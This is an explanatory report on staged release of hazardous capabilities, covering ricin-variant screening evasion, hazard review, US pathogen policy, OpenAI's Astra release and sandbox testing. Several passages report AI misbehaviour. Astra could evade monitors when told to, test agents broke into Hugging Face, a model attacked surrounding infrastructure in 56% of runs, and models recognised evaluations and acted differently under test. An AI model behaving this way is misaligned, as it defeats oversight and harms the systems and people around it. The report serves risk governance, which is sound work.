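# Staged release of hazardous technologies

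## What staged release is and why institutions use it

Staged release is a way of governing capabilities that come from new discoveries, such as the ability to break a cipher or design a protein, and whose spread could do harm. An institution that stages a release decides who may have the capability, in what setting, on what scale and from what date, and changes those terms as it learns more. The practice has roots in software security, biology and the regulation of new products, and AI developers have used it since 2019.

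Microsoft faced a choice of this kind in late 2023. Companies that make DNA to order screen each order with software that looks for sequences linked to toxins and pathogens. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, wondered whether freely available AI tools could redesign a known toxin so that the software no longer recognised it. As Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* recounts, Horvitz and the protein engineer Bruce Wittmann used AI models to generate thousands of variants of the poison ricin, changing its amino-acid sequence while preserving its structure and active sites. Two leading DNA suppliers helped test the variants, which passed the existing filters. The work was done entirely on computers, so it did not show whether the redesigned proteins would still be poisonous.

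Suppliers had to know about the gap to close it, but a full description of the method would have shown an attacker how to exploit it. Jacob Beal, a scientist at RTX BBN Technologies who worked on the fix, asked the team, "Who can we safely tell? How dangerous is this information?"

The team responded in stages. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes ten months of confidential work with partners, including DNA suppliers and biosecurity organisations, to patch the screening software. The team waited until the patches were in wide use before publishing its paper in *Science* in October 2025. Some of the material stayed restricted after publication. The team sorted its data and code into tiers by hazard and placed them with a nonprofit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science. Researchers who want access must state their identity, affiliation and intended use,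 pass review by an expert committee, and sign an agreement with non-disclosure terms.

### The stages and what each one restricts

AI protein design is dual-use, meaning it has both beneficial and harmful uses. The tools that disguised ricin also help to design medicines. An institution that holds a dual-use capability first assesses what harm the capability could do, which is called a hazard review, and then picks from the following stages.

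| Stage | Meaning | What it restricts |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | People test the capability in a contained setting, where it cannot reach the outside world | Setting |
| Limited deployment | People use it for real, under a cap on scale, place, duration or function | Scale |
| Conditional sharing | Named or vetted recipients get it once they accept conditions on its use | Recipients |
| Embargo | The institution withholds it until a set date or until a set condition holds | Time |
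| Denial | The institution decides against release and plans no end to the restriction | All release |
| General release | Anyone can have it, and nobody vets the recipients | Nothing |

Anthropic chose conditional sharing in 2026 for its AI model Claude Mythos Preview. A weakness in a widely used cipher, of the kind AI companies found and restricted that year, is better suited to an embargo, because users can move to a stronger standard while the embargo lasts.

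Ordinary software moves through release stages in a fixed order, but the table should not be read as such a sequence. GitLab's *Organizations release process*, a guide for the software company's programmers, sets out five steps for each new feature, from experimental to general availability. The audience may widen to more people or platforms, but it never narrows. This works because the only thing that changes is how many users have the feature.

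Restrictions on a hazardous capability limit different things, and several can apply at once. A laboratory might test a technique inside a containment facility (a sandbox), share the protocol with two named partners (conditional sharing), and hold back the paper until a treatment exists (an embargo). Microsoft's team likewise told the DNA suppliers before the public, and later published the paper while vetting the people who asked for the code.

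It is not always clear which of two stages is more restricted. If an institution ends a small public trial and instead gives twenty vetted laboratories unlimited use, it loosens the cap on scale but tightens the limit on recipients. Whether this is safer depends on whether the danger came from the volume of use or from a few ill-intentioned users. Promotion (a move to a less restricted stage) and demotion (a move to a more restricted one) are easy to identify when only one restriction changes, but when several change, someone has to judge whether the new stage is more restricted overall.

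The US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises on biological research open to misuse, had taken a similar view in 2007. NSABB's *Responsible Communication of Life Sciences Research with Dual Use Potential* treats content, timing and distribution as separate choices. Researchers can publish a finding as it stands, add context, or remove technical details. They can publish at once or wait for an agreed endpoint. They can give the work to everyone, to people with a need to know, or to nobody. The timing and distribution options correspond to stages in the table. The content options, which the table lacks, let an institution split a finding and put each part at a different stage. The board noted that most scientific journals could not limit distribution. In 2025 *Science* accepted the tiered arrangement for the ricin work, and Microsoft believes no leading journal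 had formally endorsed one before.

### What an institution can take back

A capability can be released as published knowledge, as a tool that people can copy, or as a hosted service that runs on its owner's machines. The form determines whether an institution can correct a mistaken release. The institution can switch off a hosted service, but it cannot take back knowledge that people have read or a tool that they have copied.

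AI developers can release the same model as a hosted service or as a downloadable file. Once a model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its parameters (the numbers set by training), the developer can no longer withdraw access. If a problem appears in a hosted model, the developer can update or shut down every instance with little disruption, as *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) points out. In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) propose hosted access for sensitive AI-run research on similar grounds. A monitored service can cut off a suspicious user instantly, whereas they consider the spread of dangerous information potentially irreversible.

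Recall has limits even for a service. Switching it off prevents future use but leaves users with whatever they have already learned or made. Recall also works only while the owner keeps the underlying files secure. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model first and planned to release the weights later. The weights leaked after 12 days, according to Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), so the model became impossible to recall earlier than planned.

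An interviewee in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) suggested publishing an AI system's research papers and general architecture first, then offering hosted access, and releasing the weights last. This is the usual order, and it does not follow revocability, since papers come first and nobody can unpublish them. It makes sense if readers would still have a lot of work to do before they could use the knowledge, as is often the case. Tomašev and colleagues note that the hands-on laboratory skill needed to make a pathogen has historically been one of the main safeguards against misuse. They also warn that AI systems connected to automated laboratories may let untrusted people do without that skill. If so, methods that have already been published become more dangerous.

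Restriction also achieves little where outsiders can rebuild the capability. The ricin team reasoned that anyone who could repeat its experiment within a few hours was already close enough to the problem to be worth including. The relevant risk for such people is marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what they can already do.

### Information hazards

Knowledge needs separate treatment because attempts to restrict it can reveal it. In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) defined an information hazard as a risk from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The definition excludes false information, though that can also do harm.

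Bostrom distinguished several ways information can cause harm, three of which bear directly on staged release. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that a capable person can develop alone. Bostrom's example is the idea of a fission bomb, and a demonstration that such a thing is possible may be enough help. An attention hazard arises when someone points out a dangerous possibility that was already public, so an adversary no longer has to search for it.

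An embargo or a vetting scheme can contain data fairly well but does much less to contain ideas. The published ricin study put a committee in control of access to sensitive code, yet any reader of *Science* now knows that AI-redesigned toxins once got past the filters. Microsoft's team could accept this because the patches were already in place. Where no defence exists, announcing a restriction may reveal the most valuable information. Bostrom warned that clumsy suppression often backfires because an adversary who notices an attempt at concealment may infer that the secret is worth pursuing. The memoir *Spycatcher*, which Bostrom calls rather dull, became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

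Bostrom's paper catalogues information hazards but deliberately leaves open how common the harms are and how they compare with the benefits of knowing more. NSABB, by contrast, started from the presumption that restrictions on scientific communication should be rare.

### The Collingridge dilemma

An institution that reviews a capability once and then decides for good makes its decision when it knows least. David Collingridge described this problem in 1980, and it is now called the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life, people can still change or stop it, but they do not know what its effects will be. By the time the effects are plain, the technology is hard to control because it is often "part of the whole economic and social fabric", as Collingridge wrote in a preface quoted in *Speculating About Robot Moral Standing*.

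One response is to try to predict a technology's effects better. In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, the philosopher Ibo van de Poel (2015) considers this worthwhile but insufficient, because some effects will still be surprises and people making predictions tend to focus on exciting but improbable scenarios, such as tiny self-replicating robots consuming the planet, and neglect more important problems. He proposes introducing a technology gradually, as an experiment on society that someone monitors and can stop. The idea owes much to Karl Popper, who argued for making social reforms in small steps and learning from mistakes.

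Van de Poel lists sixteen conditions for a responsible experiment, and several describe staging closely. The people in charge should first exhaust other reasonable ways of learning about the risks, such as laboratory tests. They should contain the risks as far as they reasonably can, watch the results, scale up deliberately, and be able and willing to stop. They should also avoid lock-in, the point at which switching to another technology becomes too hard.

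The European Union had put the same reasoning into law earlier, in its 2001 directive on genetically modified organisms. The directive's preamble sets out a "step by step" principle, under which developers may reduce containment and increase the scale of release only if evaluation of the earlier steps' effects on human health and the environment indicates that the next step can be taken. An organism must have satisfactory field tests in the ecosystems it could affect before it can be considered for the market.

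Institutions use staged release to try to learn about a technology while it is still easy to control. Sandbox testing shows what a capability can do, and a limited deployment shows how people use it. If something goes wrong, it happens on a small scale and the institution can still pull back.

How well staged release works depends on the capability. Small trials cannot reveal effects that appear only at full scale, and Van de Poel concedes that much of the uncertainty is often resolved only once a technology is in society. Tools that can be copied pose a harder problem. Collingridge described control that declines over years as society comes to depend on a technology, but the developer of an open-weight model loses control over access at the first download. If the developer hopes to learn something while it can still change course, it must do so before then.

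Staging also gives defenders time to develop countermeasures, such as patches, treatments and replacement standards, that reduce the harm a capability can do. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), an economic model of open-weight AI release, recommends tying any head start for defenders to concrete milestones, such as tested patches and protected assets. The Microsoft team did roughly this when it delayed publication until the repair was adopted. Lead time, the period between a capability's first discovery and its arrival in uncontrolled hands, is finite, and the institution does not fully control its length. It can end through rediscovery, when someone else independently discovers the withheld finding.

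During a staged release, people outside the group with early access go without the technology. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that restriction concentrates power and that wide access to capable AI may speed up the discovery of countermeasures. But they argue that for some risks, including biological ones, openness may help attackers more than defenders. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* points out that a release can narrow the gap between rich and poor actors while increasing the total amount of dangerous capability in the world. An institution that cares about both effects has no option that is best on every count.

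### How the term changed

"Staged release" once had a narrower meaning. OpenAI used the phrase in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) for releasing its GPT-2 language models smallest and least powerful first, so that findings from the weaker models could inform decisions about the stronger ones.

Later writers mostly apply the term to access. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* lists two such practices. In one, a developer offers hosted access first and releases the weights later if it is confident that the risk is minimal. In the other, the model stays hosted and the developer gives more users access over time. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia, defines staged release as giving access to a widening set of actors, with outside auditors and expert testers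 admitted before the public. Partnership on AI, in its *Deployment Guidance*, asks developers planning a phased rollout to identify their current stage and to return to the guidance as their plans progress.

In all these versions, the developer generally makes the decision about its own product. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) objects to this and proposes that regulators run the tiers and sort users by purpose.

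The meaning of staged release has changed from releasing the weakest version first to controlling who gets a finding and when. This change matters outside AI as well, because a flaw in a cipher or a way to evade DNA screening may have no weaker version to release first, whereas controlling access makes sense for almost any discovery.

The table combines stages from several fields. The practice of keeping a flaw secret until a patch is out comes from software security, and Microsoft's team deliberately borrowed it. Gradual loosening of containment comes from the regulation of modified organisms, and revocable hosted access comes from AI. No single institution appears to use all of the stages under these names, although one might under an unpublished internal policy. NSABB's options are the closest match among official lists, but they include neither a sandbox nor a limited deployment, probably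 because the board was writing about research papers, which can't be tried out on a small scale.

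## How hazard review assigns a capability to a stage

A hazard review assigns a newly discovered capability a release stage and a date for another review. Reviewers describe what the capability lets people do, model the threat, and estimate how severe the harm would be and whether anyone could reverse it. They then compare the capability with what people can already do, look for countermeasures, and record what they remain unsure of. Few institutions follow exactly this order, and reviewers often have to return to earlier steps because a countermeasure found late changes the estimate of harm.

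### The capability and the people who might misuse it

Reviewers need a specific description of the capability. If a tool finds software flaws, they need to know whether it finds them in neglected old programs or in current web browsers, whether it also writes the code that exploits them, and how much skilled help it needs. They also need to know what form the release would take, since that decides whether the owner could recall the tool.

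A threat model describes who might misuse the capability, how they would do it and what they would still lack. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, argues that AI developers often leave their assumptions about attackers unstated, which makes test results hard to interpret or compare. Zhang wants developers to specify six attributes before testing: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the domain, organisational capacity, operational infrastructure, money and time horizon. The same tool can help some people much more than others. A trained virologist might learn nothing from a protein-design model that would save a determined beginner a year of work, so a trial on virologists would miss most of the danger.

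Risk also depends on the defences protecting the people an attacker would target. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo from a meeting of experts at Oxford, suggests that government AI institutes provide information about these defences, since a company testing its own model may know little about them.

### Severity, reversibility and marginal risk

Nuclear and aviation engineers estimate the likelihood and severity of a harm together. Caputo and colleagues recommend that AI developers do the same and sort the results into tiers with fixed responses. In their illustration, a 1% chance of serious harm might be acceptable while a 5% chance is not. They think this approach suits cyber attacks, because organisations already report incidents and minor harms will probably occur before major ones. For some other risks, the estimates are too uncertain to be useful. In those cases,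 they suggest that reviewers write out representative scenarios, and rely on capability tests alone only if scenarios don't work either.

Reviewers need to estimate reversibility separately from the size of the harm. A fraud tool may cause large losses that banks can refund, whereas a published recipe for a pathogen may do no harm for years and still be impossible to withdraw. OpenAI considers reversibility when deciding which capabilities to track. It prepares for risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or irremediable.

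"Net new" refers to marginal risk, which reviewers can write as a subtraction:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

The second term is rarely zero, and reviewers often disagree about its size. Zhang describes a case from August 2025, when OpenAI was about to release its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. On a test of hands-on biological knowledge and troubleshooting, the model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and two Chinese open-weight models scored about as well. Such a model might look like a large step compared with a web search, but it looks like a small one compared with the Chinese models, which anyone could already download. OpenAI still concluded that the release could add new biological capabilities.

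A moving baseline can also mislead. If every developer compares its model with a rival's latest release, each step looks small while the total keeps growing. Caputo and colleagues point out that society accepts the combined risk from all the companies, though each company reviews only its own. A partial remedy would be to report a second comparison, against what people could do at a fixed earlier date.

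### Whether disclosure helps defenders more than attackers

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, 2020) sets out the factors that determine whether a publication helps people who would misuse it more than people who would prevent the misuse. For both groups, it matters whether they would have got the knowledge anyway and whether they can understand and apply it. Defenders also need a solution, so reviewers have to ask how much effort will go into finding one, whether an effective one exists, and how hard it will be to put in place everywhere.

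The answers to these questions tend to be favourable for software flaws. An attacker may already know about the flaw, the vendor can usually write a patch, and an automatic update can deliver it to millions of machines. This is much of the reason security researchers favour disclosure. Shevlane and Dafoe warned AI researchers who use the vocabulary of computer security against also adopting its conclusion about disclosure. Many misuses of AI exploit people and institutions, and a patch can't stop people from trusting a familiar voice on the telephone. Biological threats can be even harder to counter, because a vaccine may take years to develop and then has to reach the people who need it.

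The ricin work fitted the software pattern fairly well, because DNA suppliers could update their screening programs. But even software may fit that pattern less well than it did in 2020. Defenders have to cover every weakness, because an attacker needs only one working exploit. Zhang also cites early polling in which experts leaned towards the view that AI favours attackers, at least in the short term.

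The framework has no weights. It tells a reviewer which way each factor pushes, and someone still has to judge the sum.

### From findings to a stage

Before choosing a stage, reviewers should identify which doubts a feasible test could settle, because only those are a reason to wait for results. The table below is this report's own synthesis, and no institution has adopted it.

| Main finding | Stage it points to | When the choice goes wrong |
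|---|---|---|
| Tests can resolve the main uncertainty | Sandbox | The test leaves out the conditions that cause the harm |
| Harm grows with scale, and people can observe it | Limited deployment | The harm appears late, or a single user can cause it |
| A few users would get most of the benefit | Conditional sharing | A recipient leaks the capability or misuses it |
| A countermeasure is on its way | Embargo | Someone else finds the capability first, or the countermeasure stalls |
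| Harm would be severe and no defence is in sight | Denial | Others release it anyway, and defenders have not prepared |
| The release adds little to what people can already do | General release | The reviewers chose too generous a baseline |

When several rows apply to one capability, an institution can combine stages. If the rows conflict and the harm could be irreversible, the institution has good reason to begin with the tighter stage, since it can loosen the restrictions later.

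The last step is to set a date or an event that will reopen the decision. Caputo and colleagues want AI developers to repeat the whole review from before a model's main training run until after its deployment. Without a set date, reviewers may also forget a temporary restriction and leave it in place permanently.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose reviewers see a 2% chance that a capability is hazardous. Releasing it if it is hazardous does 1,000 units of harm, and withholding it if it is safe loses 10 units of benefit.

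- Releasing at once costs 0.02 × 1,000 = 20 in expectation.
- Refusing costs 0.98 × 10 = 9.8.

Now suppose the institution adds a test that costs 2 and releases whatever passes. The test catches 90% of hazardous capabilities and raises a false alarm on 5% of safe ones. The expected cost is 0.02 × 0.10 × 1,000 = 2 from missed hazards and 0.98 × 0.05 × 10 = 0.49 from false alarms. Including the test, the total is about 4.5, less than half the cost of refusing.

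After an alarm, the chance that the capability is hazardous is only about 27%, because safe capabilities are much more common than hazardous ones. Refusing is still right, since a 27% chance of losing 1,000 far outweighs a benefit of 10.

The harm estimate is usually the weakest number, so it is worth seeing what happens when it is wrong by a factor of ten.

| True harm | Release at once | Refuse | Test first |
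|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | **2** | 9.8 | 2.7 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 9.8 | **4.5** |
| 10,000 | 200 | **9.8** | 22.5 |

The best choice is different in each row. If the harm is 100, the test is not worth running. If it is 10,000, a capability that passes the test still has a 0.2% chance of being hazardous, or about 21 in expected harm, which is more than the benefit. Reviewers should therefore refuse the capability whatever the result, which makes the test a waste. The test would have to catch about 97% of hazards to be worth running.

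Testing stays the best choice for any harm between roughly 140 and 3,650, so an estimate of the harm within a factor of three would be accurate enough. Reviewers who cannot estimate it that closely should use the calculation to find which number matters most. An error in the 2% has almost the same effect as an error in the harm, because the formula multiplies the two.

Reversibility also lowers the expected harm in this example. If the institution can offer the capability as a small hosted trial and shut it down before the harm passes 100, the expected harm falls to 2. The trial is then better than the test as long as capping its size loses less than about 2.5 of the benefit. Reviewers should count only marginal harm throughout. If half of the harm would happen anyway through someone else's tool, they should enter 500.

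### A template for restricting research

Reviews often leave no record that an outsider could check. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes a procedure for AI safety researchers who want to withhold part of a study. A committee meets for each restriction. It includes at least the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no ties to the study and an outside expert in the field, and its members complete and sign a five-part template:

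1. A threat model covering who could misuse the material, how, and at what scale.
2. The plausibility of the misuse and the size of the expected harm.
3. Whether redaction, aggregation or controlled access could reduce the risk.
4. The level of disclosure the committee has chosen.
5. A date or condition for considering wider release.

If any part is missing, that alone is reason to reject the restriction. The burden of proof therefore falls on the people who want secrecy, which is close to NSABB's position. The committee also publishes a log entry listing the category of material withheld, the re-evaluation date and the members' names, but not the material itself. If someone contests the restriction, a new committee reviews it, and at least half of its members must have had no part in the first decision.

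Navaie's four disclosure levels are public release, public release with redactions, controlled access for vetted third parties, and delayed release. The last two match conditional sharing and embargo. There is no level for denial, since every restriction must have a re-evaluation date or condition. The template also has no separate entry for marginal risk or the benefits of release, so a committee could fill in all five parts and still restrict something that is already widely known. Adding a sixth part for marginal risk and benefits would fix this.

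### US review of pathogen research

In American biology, hazard review happens earlier, when a researcher applies for funding and before the capability exists. In 2017, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) adopted the P3CO framework, which covered proposals that HHS "reasonably anticipated" would create, transfer or use a potential pandemic pathogen made more transmissible or more virulent. Funding agencies identified these proposals and referred them to a review group, whose recommendations were nonbinding, according to The Hill's *HHS policy for monitoring gain-of-function virus research unclear, GAO says*.

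*Research Reviews*, from ASPR, the HHS preparedness office, gives the outcomes for all four projects the group reviewed. The group accepted two avian influenza projects, referred in 2018, after asking for changes that became terms of the awards. It judged that no safer method could answer the same questions equally well. It found the enhanced-pathogen work in the other two projects, referred in 2019 and 2024, unacceptable as proposed. The funder dropped that work from the 2019 project and funded no part of the 2024 one.

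Four projects in about seven years could mean that little research of this kind was going on, or that agencies referred too little of it. The second explanation is plausible. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the congressional watchdog, found in 2023 that the wording of the referral test allowed "subjective and potentially inconsistent interpretations", according to Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS' oversight of pathogen research is lacking, report finds*. HHS therefore could not be sure that it was seeing every proposal it should. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) also found no broad agreement on how far such experiments had led directly to vaccines and treatments, and it criticised HHS for not consistently publishing details of its risk reviews.

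The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) relied more on lists. According to Virginia Tech's guidance for its researchers, *Research Categories applicable to the U.S. Government Policy for Oversight*, research fell into the first category only if it involved both a listed agent or toxin and a listed experimental outcome. A second category covered pathogens of enhanced pandemic potential. The policy took effect in May 2025, the same month that Executive Order 14292 began the process of replacing it. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* noted that it was not yet clear which of the old distinctions would survive.

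On July 20, 2026, the U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaced both the 2024 policy and P3CO. It drops the earlier lists and bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning work that seeks, achieves or runs a substantial risk of any of seven outcomes and could have significant negative consequences for society. The outcomes include greater transmissibility and resistance to treatment. Research that might produce one of them goes to a single independent board, which has about 90 days to advise whether the research falls under the ban. The policy defines "might" to mean that experts would expect the outcome with non-trivial likelihood, which excludes results that are technically possible but highly unlikely.

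It is hard to say how much room this leaves for weighing benefits. The main text bans the dangerous category outright, but according to a footnote, reviewers should weigh any contribution to medical countermeasures against the harm. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some supporters of tighter regulation worry about the vague wording. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the American Society for Microbiology (ASM) considers the categories too broad and expects them to hinder the response to future outbreaks.

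The new system is still being set up. Agencies had until October 18, 2026 to establish the board, and research institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their own review committees. ASPR has announced that a federally funded research centre will administer the board, with details to follow, and has posted no reviews under the new policy. An earlier suspension of funding remains in force until the board and the agencies' guidance are in place.

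### OpenAI's "critical" threshold for Astra

AI companies tend to set thresholds in advance and then test whether a model has crossed them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development, even if the company doesn't plan to release it.

In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's maker) of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a broad goal.

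On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model then in development. While still unsure, the company paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules and introduced isolated testing environments.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported a firmer finding on September 1. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 flaws made public more recently, and during that test Astra discovered and used two zero-days. In expert-led trials, it broke through a hardened browser to run commands on the underlying computer, and it went from an ordinary account to full control of a hardened operating system.

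Two days later OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra, with different access limits for different functions. Organisations in its Daybreak Access programme got the model first and paying customers were to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that these users could have Astra review code for security, but safeguards blocked it from creating exploits. Only a small group of "alpha testers" got the full cyber capabilities. Fortune (2026) reports that the group included the US government and companies in the trusted-access programme that OpenAI declined to name. OpenAI planned to give more defenders access later through a scheme called Daybreak Blue. The model was therefore at two stages, with wide release for most of its functions and conditional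 sharing for the dangerous ones.

The split depends on the safeguards that keep ordinary users away from the restricted functions. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also uses classifiers and account monitoring, so the remaining 8.5% is not the rate at which attackers would succeed. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also discloses that Astra could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to try. OpenAI expected the safeguards to interrupt some legitimate security work as well.

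### Whether reviewers can foresee misuse

Hazard review may seem to ask too much of reviewers, because attackers look for whatever reviewers overlooked and a test covers only what its designers thought of. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can reveal a dangerous AI system but "cannot show that it is safe". Sometimes there is no attacker to model, as when AI agents that OpenAI was running through a cybersecurity test earlier in 2026 broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

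The objection holds for forecasts of particular misuses, but much of a review does not depend on them. Reviewers can establish whether they could withdraw a release, how fast it would spread and whether anyone would notice the damage, all without identifying an attacker. Those answers are enough to justify a small initial release.

Reviewers can also plan for unexpected results. Under the 2026 US policy, a researcher who gets a dangerous result that nobody intended must stop at once and notify the funding agency within 24 hours. OpenAI used the Hugging Face incident to create a new test of whether a model will attack the surrounding infrastructure when its assigned task is too hard. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so in 56% of runs, and Astra did so in none. In a later note to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI cautioned that an absence of observed failures does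 not establish reliability in other settings.

The objection still mostly holds when a release is irreversible. Navaie's principle is that safety claims should require stronger evidence as the possible failure becomes more severe and harder to reverse. By that standard, a developer should require more testing before publishing a model's weights than before offering the same model as a hosted service.

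## Testing in a sandbox

A sandbox lets people find out what a capability can do before it can hurt anyone outside. Testers bring in what they need to measure the danger, such as laboratory animals or copies of vulnerable programs, and isolate the sandbox from anything they must not damage, such as the public internet.

Testers usually want to know how much harm the capability could do with its safeguards off, and how well those safeguards hold under attack. An AI developer might first test whether a model can break into a practice network, and then whether the finished product refuses when a user asks it to do so.

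A capability can leave the sandbox without being proven harmless, as long as reviewers learn enough from testing to choose the next stage of release. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra despite its high scores on hacking tests because the results showed which functions to reserve for vetted users. A test that leaves reviewers as unsure as before gives them no reason to release anything, even if nothing went wrong.

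### Biosafety levels

Laboratories that handle microbes grade their containment from 1 to 4. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the National Institutes of Health publish the main American guide, *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*. Lab Manager's *What Are Biosafety Levels?* explains that each level combines work practices, safety equipment and building design, and adds to the requirements of the level below.

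| Level | Typical microbes | What the level adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Well-understood ones that rarely make healthy adults ill, such as *Bacillus subtilis* | Trained staff, hand washing, limited access during experiments |
| 2 | Ones that cause disease, mostly through cuts, splashes or swallowing, such as *Salmonella* | Warning signs, care with needles, ventilated cabinets for work that could throw droplets into the air |
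| 3 | Ones that can cause serious disease when people breathe them in, such as tuberculosis | Cabinets for all open work, two sets of self-closing doors, air that flows inward |
| 4 | Often fatal ones with no reliable vaccine or treatment, such as Marburg virus | An airlock, sealed cabinets or full-body suits with their own air supply, filtered exhaust, decontamination of everything that leaves |

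Biosafety Level 1 is suitable for school teaching (*Summary of Biosafety Level-1 & 2 for Infectious Agents*). Level 4 work typically needs its own building or a completely isolated part of one (SafetySkills, *Biosafety Levels in the Laboratory*).

A biosafety level describes the room and the procedures. Microbes have a separate scale of risk groups, also from 1 to 4, and Lab Manager warns that people who confuse the two have usually skipped the risk assessment. A microbe's risk group and the biosafety level it requires can differ because the danger depends partly on the work. HIV belongs to risk group 3, but a hospital can test blood samples for it at level 2. A laboratory that grows the virus in large, concentrated batches needs level 3.

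### Isolated computers for AI models

An AI developer's sandbox is a set of computers with no intended route to the internet or to the company's other systems. OpenAI describes its environment for cybersecurity tests this way and says it disables certain safeguards during the tests so that the results reflect what a model can do. If the model refused every request, testers would learn little about what someone could obtain by getting around the refusals. But disabling safeguards also makes the developer depend more heavily on the sandbox to contain the model.

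AI developers do not appear to share a scale for their test environments, although Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels on biosafety levels in 2023. A shared scale would be harder to write for AI than for biology because an AI sandbox consists largely of software, and breaking software is one of the abilities that developers test for. Containment is therefore weakest against the models that most need it. A virus cannot study its containment, and a more lethal strain is no better at escaping from a laboratory.

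### Choosing containment before the hazard is known

Testers have to choose the containment before they run the test, because measuring the danger without containment would expose them to it. They must base the choice on an estimate of the danger, and err towards stricter containment when an escape would be irreversible.

Biologists faced this problem in the 1970s with recombinant DNA, which is made by joining genetic material from different organisms. Researchers could now put genes from an animal virus into a bacterium that lives in the human gut, and nobody knew whether the altered bacterium would cause disease. As The Scientist recounts, a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg called for an international moratorium. In February 1975, scientists, policymakers and journalists met at Asilomar, in California, to work out how the research could resume.

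Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, recommended that researchers match containment to the estimated risk of each experiment, on a scale of minimal, low, moderate and high. They conceded that the first estimates would be largely intuitive. For instance, they placed DNA from warm-blooded animals in a stricter category than DNA from cold-blooded ones because it seemed more likely to carry hidden viruses that could infect people. They also wanted to postpone some experiments, including cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens.

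In addition to physical barriers, the scientists called for biological containment, which meant using strains of bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. If someone dropped a flask or left a door open, the escaped microbes would probably die. Combining the two barriers helped because a mistake with one would not normally disable the other.

Asilomar's rules became the model for NIH's guidelines, according to the encyclopedia entry *Asilomar Conference*. Berg and colleagues had expected protection to start high and change as knowledge improved. NIH issued its guidelines in 1976, began to loosen them in 1978, and had exempted most recombinant DNA experiments by the early 1980s. Part of the evidence for loosening them came from a sandbox test. Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of NIH put the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria inside a maximum-containment laboratory, exposed mice to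 the bacteria, and found them far less infectious than the virus.

Asilomar is good evidence that an institution can start strict and relax later. It is weaker evidence that the containment worked, because recombinant DNA turned out to be much safer than people had feared, and laxer rules might have turned out just as well. It also helped that most of the people able to do the experiments were willing to wait, which may not be true in other cases.

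### What sandbox tests miss

A sandbox has no real users and no real adversaries. Testers may spend two weeks on a tool that attackers will have for years, and attackers can combine it with tools that did not exist during the test. Ordinary users also do things that no tester would think of. Harms that appear only at scale will not show up in a sandbox.

A technology may also behave differently because it is being tested. Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. AI models can do something similar without anyone designing them to. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that leading models could tell test transcripts from those from real use much better than chance, though not as well as people could. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*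 (Schoen et al., 2025) found that models were less likely to take covert, forbidden actions when their reasoning mentioned that they might be in a test.

Sandbox tests can show that a model is dangerous, but not that it is safe. If a model fails to break into a practice network, it may lack the ability, the testers may not have tried hard enough, or the model may have held back. Developers can make holding back less likely by making tests look more like ordinary work, but they cannot easily confirm that they have succeeded.

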